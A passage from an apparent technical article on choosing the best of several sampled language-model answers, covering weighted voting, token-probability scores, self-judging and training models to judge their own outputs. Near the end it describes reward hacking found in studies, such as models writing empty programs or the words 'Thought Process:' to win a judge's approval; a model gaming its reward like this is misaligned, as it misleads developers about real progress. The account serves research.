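$$W(a)=\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}s_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the final answer of sample $i$ and $s_i$ is its score. The answer with the largest total wins. If every sample has the same score, this is an ordinary vote. Toshniwal and colleagues found that it worked better than taking the top-scored sample when a separately trained model supplied the scores, though their reported result with that model, 66.8%, was still below the plain vote's 68.4%.

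In the invented pool of eight, the three correct samples have grades of 10, 10 and 8, which total 28. The grades of the four samples that answer 18 total 39, so the weighted vote is wrong too. To match that total, the three correct samples would need an average grade a third higher than the other four, which is impossible when grades are saturated.

This suggests that comparison and weighted voting could work well together. On the tournament problem with the answer 1/576, 45 samples were correct and 67 agreed on 576. The example solution that answered 576 averaged 9.95 when graded alone. If all 67 scored the same, the 45 correct samples would need an average above 14.8 to win the weighted vote, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 10. In groups of four, the same solution averaged 2.60, so the correct samples would need an average of only about 3.9. No experiment has tested this on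 the full pool, and the other wrong solutions may have scored higher in groups.

A weighted vote can still miss a very rare correct answer. On AIME problem 11, the one sample with the correct answer, 601, contributes 0.98. The 124 samples that answered 1 would beat that total even if their average score were 1%. Raising every score to the tenth power before adding would have let 601 win, because it shrinks 0.36 to almost nothing and 0.98 only to 0.82. But a high power makes the vote depend mostly on the top scores again, so one overrated sample can win. Users would have to tune the power on solved problems.

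Another way to combine ranking and voting is to run the judge several times and take a vote over its picks, as GenSelect does, but this reduces only the judge's random errors.

### Merging duplicates first

Having a judge compare samples with the same final answer is wasteful, so CAPS merges them first. In the invented pool, merging reduces eight samples to three answers, which cuts the number of possible pairs from 28 to three. The saving is larger on AIME problem 11, where 200 samples gave 15 different answers. A round robin would take 105 comparisons instead of 19,900, and would still compare the correct answer directly with every other answer.

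Merging has two drawbacks. One sample has to represent each answer, so an answer can lose because that sample is badly written, even if another sample with the same answer would have won. The judge also no longer has information about how many samples gave each answer. Chen and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the poor results of another GPT-4o judge they tried, which was given up to eight merged plans without vote counts and ranged from 6 tasks better to 22 tasks worse than the vote. CAPS keeps the counts out of the prompt and uses them to arrange comparisons and break ties. Including them in the prompt might also help, although a judge that simply picked the answer with the larger count would add nothing to the vote.

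### When there are no votes to count

Two correct programs rarely match line by line, so a plain vote over programs doesn't work. Running them on the same inputs and grouping those with matching outputs makes voting possible, but it requires inputs and a safe place to run the code. Voting helps even less with proofs, because every attempt ends with the statement it was supposed to prove, and only the reasoning shows which attempts are valid.

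Exact matching sometimes counted equivalent disaster plans as different, even though the plans were structured. In a check of 60 votes marked wrong, three of the winning plans were equivalent to the correct one and only listed independent steps in a different order. The other 57 contained real errors.

Without a vote, a judge only has to beat an arbitrary sample, such as the first one, which is an easier baseline. The fix-and-break rule still applies. On the 300 software issues described earlier, comparison fixed 21 more than it broke, relative to taking the first patch. Mirzaei makes the same point about prose and regards mathematics as the area where self-judging has the strongest alternative to beat.

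For open-ended text, a program can approximate a vote by grouping responses with similar meanings. Ahmed and Elafifi used a separate model to turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, clustered responses whose numbers were close, and returned the most central response of the largest cluster. On 200 mathematics problems, where the method clusters final answers, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 59% with one sample to 67.5% with 32. On 120 open-ended requests, none of the three small models they tested gained more than 0.30 points out of 10.

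This is probably because the responses were nearly all alike. With eight responses per request, the largest cluster typically held 97% of them. When asked "Should I buy a horse?", the model began all 64 responses the same way and varied only the list of things to consider. Before instruction training, the model's responses were much more varied, with the largest cluster typically holding 38% of them, but they were worse.

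Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 did not solve the problem. It lowered quality by 0.81 points, and voting over the more varied responses recovered only 0.17 points.

These results limit what voting can do for text, but they don't rule out a benefit from judging. The clusters reflect overall similarity, so two responses with the same outline can land together even if one contains a factual error, and a judge comparing them might notice the error. Ahmed and Elafifi tried only one form of self-judging, asking the model for its most consistent response. That gained 0.33 points with eight samples and nothing measurable with 64. They did not ask the model which response was best, the comparison that matters most when voting isn't possible.

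## When ranking beats the model's own probabilities

A model can score each sample by its token probabilities even when no two answers match, as with programs and prose. These scores take almost no extra computation, while a judge has to process every sample a second time, so judging is worthwhile only if it picks better answers than the scores do.

### Four scores that need no judge

Suppose a sample has $n$ tokens, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$, given the question and the tokens before it. The two simplest scores are the sum and the average of the log-probabilities:

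$$S_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i,\qquad S_{\text{avg}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i .$$

The sum of the token log-probabilities is the log-probability of the whole text. It penalises length, so it can rank samples differently from the average. In the invented example below, sample B repeats sample A word for word and then restates the result in 100 easily predicted tokens, with an average log-probability of −0.10.

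| Sample | Tokens | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −30 | −0.30 |
| B | 200 | −40 | −0.20 |

The sum selects A and the average selects B, although both contain the same solution, so the average can favour padded answers. Kang, Zhao and Song found in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* that the average even favoured responses that never reached an answer, often because the model had started repeating itself.

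Their alternative, self-certainty, uses the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and $p_{i,j}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$, then

$$\text{self-certainty}=-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\left(V\,p_{i,j}\right).$$

Self-certainty is zero when every token is equally likely, and it grows as the model concentrates probability on a few. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the position would score 0.51 whichever token the model picked. The log-probability would be −0.11 for the likelier token and −2.30 for the other. In their tests, self-certainty hardly changed with the length of the response, while the other measures they tried favoured longer responses.

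An average over thousands of tokens can hide one shaky passage. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, therefore look for the weakest stretch of a solution. Their method, DeepConf, scores each position by its $k$ most probable tokens, averages those scores over a sliding window of $w$ tokens (usually 2,048), and takes the lowest window:

$$C_i=-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_{i,(j)},\qquad C_{\text{lowest}}=\min_t\ \frac1w\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t}C_i ,$$

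where $p_{i,(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest probability at position $i$. Despite the minus sign, a higher $C_i$ means more confidence. With $k=2$, probabilities of 90% and 5% give 1.55, while 50% and 45% give 0.75. As Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, point out, this measures how peaked the distribution is, and not how likely the chosen token was.

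Suppose one solution has window scores of 18, 18, 18 and 10, and another has 15 throughout. Ranking by average picks the first solution, 16 to 15, but ranking by lowest window picks the second, 15 to 10. Fu and colleagues associate such dips with words like "wait" and "think again", which they say often come before errors. But a model may also write those words just before it catches a mistake, so a dip isn't always a bad sign.

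### Likely text and correct text

Training teaches a model to predict text, so the probability it assigns to a solution mostly measures how typical that solution is of what the model would write. Correct steps are often typical, but so are common mistakes.

The most probable text may not be typical. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence is all heads, but nobody expects to see that in a long run of flips. Its average log-probability is −0.51 per flip, compared with −0.67 for a sequence with 60% heads, so choosing the sequence with the highest average would always select all heads. Something similar happens when a language model gets stuck repeating a sentence.

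In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested models from the Qwen and Olmo families on six benchmarks. Across the different questions in a benchmark, more probable answers tended to be correct more often, especially in mathematics. Among repeated answers to the same question, they found no consistent relationship between probability and correctness.

A likely reason is that easy questions tend to get answers that are both probable and correct. Every sample in a pool answers the same question, so difficulty doesn't vary within the pool. Within a pool, probability and correctness were more strongly related when the model got more of its samples right.

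Korman's results show how much the usefulness of log-probability depends on the task. On mixed problems with 32 samples, choosing by the model's own log-probability was right 75.7% of the time on Countdown puzzles, compared with 56.1% for a random pick. On GSM8K's school mathematics, it was right 63.1% of the time, slightly less than the 63.8% for a random pick.

*Reasoning or Fluency?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested whether such scores reflect the logic of a solution. Three small open models wrote 10 solutions per question, and the researchers chose among the solutions by log-probability, self-certainty or entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. They then recalculated the scores while hiding all earlier reasoning steps from the model. If the scores depended on whether each step followed from the last, the chosen solutions should have become much less accurate, but their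 average accuracy over five benchmarks fell by only 0.2 to 2.3 points, depending on the model.

Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mainly capture fluency. The evidence is good but not uniform, since Llama-3.1-8B lost 6.8 points on one mathematics benchmark. Even a two-point loss may be a large part of the scores' gain over a random pick.

### What a second look can add

A model judges its own samples with the same weights it used to write them, so anything it adds has to come from further computation, not new facts. It assigned each early token a probability before the rest of the answer existed, so that probability can't reflect a contradiction that appears twenty lines later. When judging, the model has the finished text, so it can put the result back into the original equations, redo a doubtful step, or notice a conflict with another sample.

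Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for this extra information in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions, stated its confidence, and then judged whether each answer was correct. It accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its incorrect ones. Among the incorrect answers, log-probability was no better than chance at predicting which the model would reject, while the model's stated confidence predicted this fairly well.

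The verdicts therefore depend on something that log-probability misses, but this may not make them better at identifying correct answers. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well a score separates correct from incorrect answers. It equals the chance that a randomly picked correct answer scores higher than a randomly picked incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for its log-probability.

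The next step gives better evidence that a second look helps. When Gemma could revise its answer, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma always wrote its most likely answer, so the gain can't be explained by randomly sampling a better answer the second time.

The most relevant test of choosing within a pool is in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025). Nine open models generated 30 samples per question on four benchmarks. The researchers measured how often a correct sample scored higher than an incorrect one for the same question, which is AUROC restricted to pairs from one pool. They also used each score to weight a vote among 10 samples, and calculated how many samples an unweighted vote would need to match the weighted one.

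| Score | Correct sample scores higher | Samples an ordinary vote needs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Average log-probability | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 62.3% | 18.6 |

P(True), the probability the model gives to its answer being right, beat log-probability by 3.3 points. It also took little extra compute, because the model could reuse its computation from writing the sample and only had to process about 20 more tokens and write one. The other two forms of judging did worse than log-probability, although stated confidence came close in the vote.

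*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found a similar order across questions. Log-probability had an AUROC of 0.62–0.80, compared with 0.51–0.68 for the model's stated numerical confidence. A developer who can read token probabilities therefore gains little by asking the model how confident it is.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also show why well-calibrated confidence can be useless for choosing among answers to the same question. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions right and 5% of hard ones, and its confidence is always 0.95 when the question is easy and 0.05 when it is hard. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but all its answers to any one question get the same score.

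### One multiple-choice answer at a time

A second look can help much more when the scores are used to compare answers to different questions. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had five small open models choose an answer to each multiple-choice question by average log-probability. Each model then read its choice and gave a probability that it was true. The table shows the AUROC of this check and of the two log-probability scores, which need no second call.

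| Model | ARC-Challenge: average | ARC-Challenge: sum | ARC-Challenge: check | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: sum | TruthfulQA: check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
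| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the check raised Qwen-7B's AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886. Much of that gain was available for free, because the sum already reached 0.753. (The comparison is slightly loose, since the sum sometimes chose a different answer and Phalod scored it on its own choices.)

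On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the check helped Qwen-7B only a little and did worse than the average log-probability for three of the five models. The summed log-probability beat the check for every model. A model that has learned a popular falsehood may well accept it again when it checks, but Phalod offers this only as an interpretation because the two benchmarks differ in several ways. Rewording the prompt to present the task as an audit raised Qwen-1.5B's result on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

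The two weakest models were right on about 28% of the ARC questions, close to guessing on a test that mostly has four options, so they had little knowledge to check their answers with. DeepSeek's model was trained to reason at length, but here it had to reply "true" or "false" immediately.

The study measures confidence in one answer per question, which a system needs to decide whether to answer. With the check, Qwen-7B could answer 46.3% of the ARC questions at a 10% error rate, compared with 33.4% for the sum and 0.9% for the average. The study doesn't test choosing among several sampled answers to the same question. A score that mainly separates easy questions from hard ones would do well in this study but wouldn't help with that choice.

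### Self-certainty against the vote

Kang and colleagues tested selection within pools of samples from Llama-3.1-8B. Each pool had 32 samples per question on LiveBench-Math and 64 on the other benchmarks, including CRUXEval-O, where the task is to predict the output of Python code.

| How the answer was chosen | LiveBench-Math | GSM8K | MATH | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample with a readable answer | 17.7% | 82.1% | 49.1% | 42.9% |
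| Average log-probability | 18.3% | 87.8% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Self-certainty | 22.0% | 88.9% | 56.7% | 45.8% |
| Universal self-consistency | not reported | 85.7% | not reported | 41.3% |
| Majority vote | 26.3% | 91.0% | 63.4% | 50.4% |

Self-certainty beat average log-probability on all four benchmarks, but the vote beat both. Universal self-consistency, which prompts the model to pick its most consistent sample, did worse than self-certainty on the two benchmarks with results for both. The small model's trouble with long prompts probably explains much of this gap, because the two methods were about equal on three benchmarks when there were only eight samples.

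On LiveCodeBench, where there are no matching answers to count, self-certainty with eight samples solved 21.2% of problems for Llama, and universal self-consistency solved 19.0%. For the much larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the figures were 54.7% and 54.5%. For universal self-consistency, the model was prompted to pick the most consistent program rather than the correct one, so these results are not evidence against judging in general.

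Self-certainty can also weight a vote. Kang and colleagues rank the $N$ samples and give the one in place $r$ a weight of $(N-r+1)^p$, where $p$ controls how much the ranking matters. In their example, one glass costs \$5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and the task is to find the price of 16 glasses. Six samples, ranked by self-certainty, answer 12.5, 64, 64, 50, 50 and 50. The top-ranked answer and the most common answer are both wrong, but with $p=1$ the correct answer, 64, gets $5+4=9$ points and the other two get 6 each. In practice, the gain over a plain vote was small. On MATH, the best value of $p$ they tried raised accuracy from 63.4% to 64.1%.

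### Stopping weak solutions early

DeepConf also combines confidence with voting, but most of its benefit comes from discarding samples. When Fu and colleagues weighted 512 votes by average confidence, accuracy differed from that of a plain vote by at most 0.4 points, presumably because the weights were similar. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, keeping only the 10% of samples with the best lowest-window scores beat the best majority-vote result by an average of 5.3 points on four mathematics contests.

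Strict filtering can lower accuracy when the model is confident in wrong answers. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on the Harvard–MIT contest fell from 92.9% to 88.9% when the vote included only the 10% of samples that were most confident in their last 2,048 tokens.

Another advantage of the lowest window is that a system can calculate it while the model is still writing. DeepConf first completes a few samples to set a threshold, then stops any later sample whose confidence drops below it. It also stops drawing samples once the votes largely agree. On AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B, the strict version used 84.7% fewer tokens than a full vote and scored 97.9% instead of 97.1%.

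Buvanesh and colleagues compared this with having the model judge its own unfinished solutions. Their search pauses every 2,048 tokens, and the model grades each partial solution on how likely it is to lead to a correct answer. It does this three times, with the solutions in random groups of four. The search then drops the lowest-graded quarter and continues with the rest. After four rounds, about 41 of 128 solutions remain if none has finished early. The model completes these, and SCORPIO picks the winner.

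The judging takes extra calls, so DeepConf started with twice as many samples to keep the total computation comparable. Both methods used GPT-OSS-20B. On AIME 2024, where the model usually succeeds in a single attempt, they reached about the same peak accuracy. On the programming problems of LiveCodeBench v6, the search with judging scored 10 points higher than the best alternative, a difference of about 13 of the 131 problems. The alternatives also included a separately trained model that scored partial solutions one at a time.

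Buvanesh and colleagues suggest that confidence scores, which take little compute, are enough when the model is already good at the task. Another possible explanation is the final step. On AIME, DeepConf could take a weighted vote among the surviving answers, but with programs it had to return the single most confident one. Some of the 10 points may therefore come from a better choice of final program rather than better choices about which solutions to drop along the way. Running both searches with the same final judge would separate the two effects.

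With 128 starting solutions, grading each partial solution up to three times per pause instead of once improved final accuracy by 2 to 6 points across two models and three benchmarks.

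## Training a model to judge its own answers

Few of the judges described so far were trained specifically to judge. A developer can train a model to do this by having it judge its own solutions to problems with known answers and rewarding correct verdicts. Without known answers, the model's own verdicts can serve as the reward, but this can reinforce its mistakes.

### From solving to judging

When a model learns to solve problems by reinforcement learning, it usually writes several solutions to each one. A program checks them against an answer key or a set of tests and gives each a reward $r_i$, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A solution's *advantage* is its reward minus the average for the $n$ solutions in its group:

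$$A_i=r_i-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}r_j .$$

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one of four solutions is correct, it has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes how the same procedure can train a pointwise judge. The prompt contains a question and one of the model's own solutions, and the model must judge whether the solution is correct. A program already has the correct label, so it can reward every verdict that matches. In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) jointly trained one model to solve problems and judge solutions. They report that this raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark by over 20% when the model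 drew several samples per problem.

Comparative training puts two or more solutions in the prompt. A pointwise judge can learn from any labelled solution, but a comparative judge learns little from solutions that are all equally good or bad. The developer's choice of which solutions to show together therefore matters a great deal.

### V1-PairRL

Singh and colleagues designed V1-PairRL to train one model to write programs and to grade them in pairs. For each problem, training has four steps:

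1. The model writes four programs.
2. Each program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.
3. The model makes four comparisons, each time grading two programs from 1 to 10.
4. Each comparison earns a reward for grades close to the truth, and the model learns from both kinds of reward, with equal weight.

Let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the two grades, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $y_A$ and $y_B$ be 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. The reward for a comparison is

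$$r=\frac12\sum_{i\in\{A,B\}}\mathbf 1\big[\,|v_i-y_i|\le0.2\,\big]\,\big(1-|v_i-y_i|\big),$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the grade is within 0.2 of the truth and 0 if it isn't. Giving a correct program 0.9 and an incorrect one 0.1 earns 0.9. Giving them 0.9 and 0.5 earns only 0.45, although this puts them in the right order. The model therefore learns to give accurate grades while looking at two programs, and not just to name the better one.

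### Two ways the training collapsed

Without the 0.2 limit, the judge learned to give every program a grade of about 0.5. Singh and colleagues explain that a middle grade is safe because it is never very wrong. Suppose the judge thinks a program is correct with probability $p$. Without the limit, a grade of $v$ has an expected reward of

$$p\,v+(1-p)(1-v).$$

Without the limit, a grade of 0.5 always earns 0.5. If $p=0.6$, the top grade does better, earning 0.6 on average, but a judge that can barely tell good programs from bad ones gains very little by giving an extreme grade. With the limit, a middle grade earns nothing, while the top grade still earns 0.6 on average. Removing the limit also made the model worse at writing programs.

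With this limit, a judge that is 60% sure an answer is correct and one that is 95% sure both maximize their expected reward by giving the top grade, so the grades may stop showing how confident the judge is. That could weaken V1-Infer, the tournament described earlier, which uses the gap between two grades as a measure of confidence. A reward of $1-(v-y)^2$ would be highest on average when $v=p$, but it would allow middle grades again.

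In the other collapse, the model started writing empty or obviously wrong programs, which are easy to judge. If both programs in a pair are empty, the judge can give both the lowest grade and get almost the full reward. Singh and colleagues prevent this by using only pairs with at least one correct program, so judging gives no reward on a problem where every program fails.

It is less clear why the judging reward should affect the writing, since the model earns it for its grades. The reason may be that both skills use the same weights. Once all four programs for a problem fail, their advantages are zero, so the writing reward doesn't train the model to write better ones, but the reward for easy judging would keep changing the weights.

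The rule may also teach the judge to treat at least one program in every pair as correct, even when both are wrong. The judge never trains on a pair in which both programs deserve a low grade, and giving two low grades can earn at most half the reward.

### Better judging or better writing?

Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 150 steps on a set of 24,000 programming problems. They compared V1-PairRL with two alternatives that also produced eight outputs per problem. One wrote eight programs and did no judging, and the other wrote four programs and made four separate judgements, with the same 0.2 limit. The table shows V1-PairRL's lead in percentage points. "After selection" means the model chose from 16 of its own programs.

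| Benchmark | Over pointwise training, after selection | Over writing-only training, after selection | Over writing-only training, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 6.5 (53.9% against 47.4%) | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| CodeContests | 7.3 | 8.9 | 8.7 |

The pair-trained model's lead over the pointwise-trained model is partly due to more judging. It made 32 comparisons per problem to reach 53.9%, while the pointwise-trained model graded each of its 16 programs once.

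The comparison with writing-only training is a fairer test because both models used V1-Infer with the same number of comparisons. V1-PairRL's lead in that test was about the same with selection as without it, which suggests that the training mostly improved the model's ability to write answers. On CodeContests, V1-PairRL's single attempts were also about 6 points better than the pointwise-trained model's, which could account for most of the 7.3-point lead.

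The training may still have improved the judging somewhat, because selection usually has less room to improve results when a model already writes better answers. Having each trained model judge the same programs would settle this. Singh and colleagues suggest that practice in judging could also help a model check its work as it writes, which would explain the better single attempts.

Singh and colleagues also tested a judge that practised only on programs the model had written before training began. With V1-Infer, it scored 5.2 points below V1-PairRL on LiveCodeBench v5, 4.2 below on v6 and 6.1 below on CodeContests, according to their project page. Based on these figures and the table, it scored below the writing-only model on both versions of LiveCodeBench, so practising judging on old samples may be worse than not practising it at all.

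A separate judge can also be less useful when the answers it scores differ from those it was trained on. *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (2025) found that general-purpose scoring models added little when the model writing the answers had already been trained on specific reasoning tasks, and attributed this to such a mismatch.

In the first version of their paper, Singh and colleagues reported gains of 7–9% after selection for V1-PairRL. In their ICML 2026 abstract, they give a range of 3.8 to 10 percentage points and extend the claim from programming to mathematics and tasks without checkable answers. The largest gain for a single attempt is still 8.7 points. The 1.9-point lead on LiveCodeBench v6 is below even the new range.

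### Learning to pick from a list

GenSelect, which shows the judge a list of solutions and asks for the best, originally relied on large models with no special training in selection. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, for the same task, rewarding it whenever it picked a correct solution.

The original Qwen3-1.7B wrote the solutions for the training lists. For mathematics, Toshniwal and colleagues kept 37,000 problems that the model solved less than half the time. They made up to four lists per problem and dropped any prompt longer than 16,000 tokens. Each list had 2 to 16 solutions, at least one of them correct but no more than half. They built the programming lists in a similar way, using tests to label the programs.

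This filtering keeps the task from being too easy, because a random pick from a list of mostly correct solutions would usually earn the reward. It also keeps correct solutions from being the majority, although they can still be the largest group if the wrong answers differ. Training therefore encourages the judge to consider more than how often each answer appears.

The table shows the results when the judge chose among eight solutions from the original 1.7B model.

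| How the answer was chosen | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 45.4% | 37.9% | 25.0% | 33.5% |
| Untrained 1.7B judge | 48.8% | 38.3% | 26.7% | 34.7% |
| Majority vote | 63.3% | 52.6% | 25.0% | not applicable |
| 1.7B judge trained on mathematics | 65.0% | 54.2% | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| 1.7B judge trained on programs | 57.1% | 44.6% | 26.3% | 36.8% |
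| Untrained 8B judge | 65.8% | 55.4% | 38.8% | 41.2% |
| Perfect chooser | 70.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 45.6% |

Training on mathematics raised the share of headroom recovered on AIME 2024 from 14% to 80%. On all three contests, the trained judge came close to an untrained model almost five times its size. It was also useful for choosing among solutions from stronger models. With eight solutions from Qwen3-8B, it scored 56.3% on HMMT, where a perfect chooser would have scored 56.7%.

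The improvement over voting is much less certain. On each AIME contest, the lead was less than two points, or about half a problem out of 30. On HMMT it was 11.3 points, or three to four problems. Only the judge trained on mathematics beat voting, although Toshniwal and colleagues write that their trained judges did. The judge trained on programs did worse than voting in eight of nine combinations of writer and contest.

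Training helped less with choosing programs. Toshniwal and colleagues point out that a program with a bug can pass a limited set of tests, so training sometimes rewards the judge for a bad choice. Programs also differ in more ways that matter, such as speed and how they handle unusual inputs.

### Learning from its own verdicts

All of this training depends on an answer key or tests. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a model can improve using only its own verdicts. Its main test uses knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is lying.

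For each puzzle, the model wrote eight solutions and judged each one 16 times. In the standard setting, a solution became a good example if at least 60% of its verdicts (10 or more) accepted it, and a bad example if at least 60% rejected it. The procedure discarded solutions with a closer split.

The model then trained on pairs of one good and one bad example, using direct preference optimization (DPO). For a puzzle $x$, a good example $y_w$ and a bad one $y_l$, DPO minimizes

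$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to a solution, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a fixed earlier copy gives to it, $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The expression falls as the good example becomes more likely relative to the bad one, whether or not the "good" example is correct.

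Qi and colleagues compared this with the same training using true labels. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on puzzles with two to eight people.

| Training | Labels from the model's own verdicts | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Puzzles with 2–3 people | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Puzzles with 2–3 people, then 4–5 | 44.8% | 53.3% |

In both cases, the model's own verdicts produced about 62% of the improvement that true labels did. True labels were more useful in the second stage. A model that used its own verdicts in the first stage and true labels in the second also reached 53.3%, but with the order reversed it reached at most 48.0%.

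The gains are surprising because the model was such a poor judge before training. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, Gemma 3 4B accepted 26 correct and 21 incorrect ones. After one round of training, it accepted 31 correct and 9 incorrect ones, although it was trained only to write solutions. The 1B model initially accepted 16 correct and 15 incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Its accuracy on the puzzles rose from 7.8% to 8.4% at the strictest threshold and fell at the others.

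When the judge also explained what was wrong and the model revised its solution, the 12B model reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% reached with true labels. Outside the puzzles, training on its own verdicts improved the 4B model's score by only 1.6 points on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems and not at all on school mathematics.

This training mostly made the 4B model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Three rounds on the easier puzzles raised its pass@1 from 31.0% to 44.1%, while its pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. In effect, training did some of the selection in advance, which left a judge less room to improve the results.

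### When mistakes cancel and when they build up

Repeating the verdicts and discarding close splits removes doubtful labels but keeps the judge's consistent mistakes. Suppose the judge accepts every sample with a grade of 8 or more in the invented pool of eight answers, where the right answer is 12. It accepts three samples with the answer 12 and four with the answer 18, and rejects only y7, whose answer is 7. Of the seven possible training pairs, three train the model to prefer 12 to 7 and four train it to prefer 18 to 7. No pair trains it to prefer 12 to 18, so the training reinforces 18, the more common wrong answer, and discourages only 7.

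Rewards based on majority voting can have the same effect. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns the reward, so the model gives that answer more often and it wins the next vote by a larger margin.

Many wrong labels do less damage than this suggests, because each update to a model combines signals from many problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared updates based on majority votes with updates based on true answers. In all five models tested, the two pointed in the same direction on average, within the margin of error. The wrong votes pushed the model in unrelated directions and mostly cancelled out, while the useful signals added up.

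They also proved a simple result for random mistakes. If $G$ is the update from correct rewards and each reward is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently and less than half the time, then the expected update is

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,G.$$

If errors are independent and 30% of rewards are wrong, the expected update is 40% as large but points in the same direction. This may be why Gemma 3 4B improved despite being a poor judge, although nobody measured whether its errors were independent.

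Mistakes that follow a pattern do not cancel out. When Wilson and colleagues reversed the same share of rewards, but always for the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones, the update no longer pointed in the right direction. A judge that overrates long or confident solutions on every problem would make mistakes of this kind. Updates based on a separately trained scoring model were also measurably worse than those based on true answers.

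Even for votes, the result covers only one update at a time. The model trained on true answers still finished ahead, and Wilson and colleagues expect errors to build up when training returns to the same problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a run with majority-vote rewards in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps. The rewards kept rising, so a developer without an answer key would have thought the model was improving.

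A model can also learn to produce whatever its judge wrongly accepts. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to approve. In V1-PairRL, such an output would fail the tests and get no reward.

True labels for only some of the problems can help a great deal if the developer chooses the right ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers targeted them instead of choosing at random. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the most valuable labels were those that would change the advantages most. Its best results came from using the true answers to select which problems to label, so they show what is possible with ideal targeting.

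### Rejecting a batch or naming a winner

A pointwise judge can reject every solution to a problem. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, all the advantages are then zero and the model learns nothing from that batch. Qi and colleagues' procedure also skips such a problem, because there is no good example to pair with a bad one. Learning nothing from the problem is the best outcome if every solution is in fact wrong.

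A judge that only names winners can't show whether any of the answers are correct. Suppose four wrong solutions play a round robin and win three, two, one and none of their matches. If the reward is the share of matches won, the first solution has an advantage of 0.5 above the group's average, so training makes a wrong solution more likely. If all four are correct, the rewards are spread the same way, and training makes a correct solution less likely. In both cases the model learns whatever decided the matches, which could be length or tone.

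Comparing solutions teaches a judge more when the batch contains both correct and incorrect ones, especially if a judge scoring each one alone would accept them all. Grading solutions together could offer the advantages of both methods, but V1-PairRL doesn't train its judge to reject both solutions in a pair.

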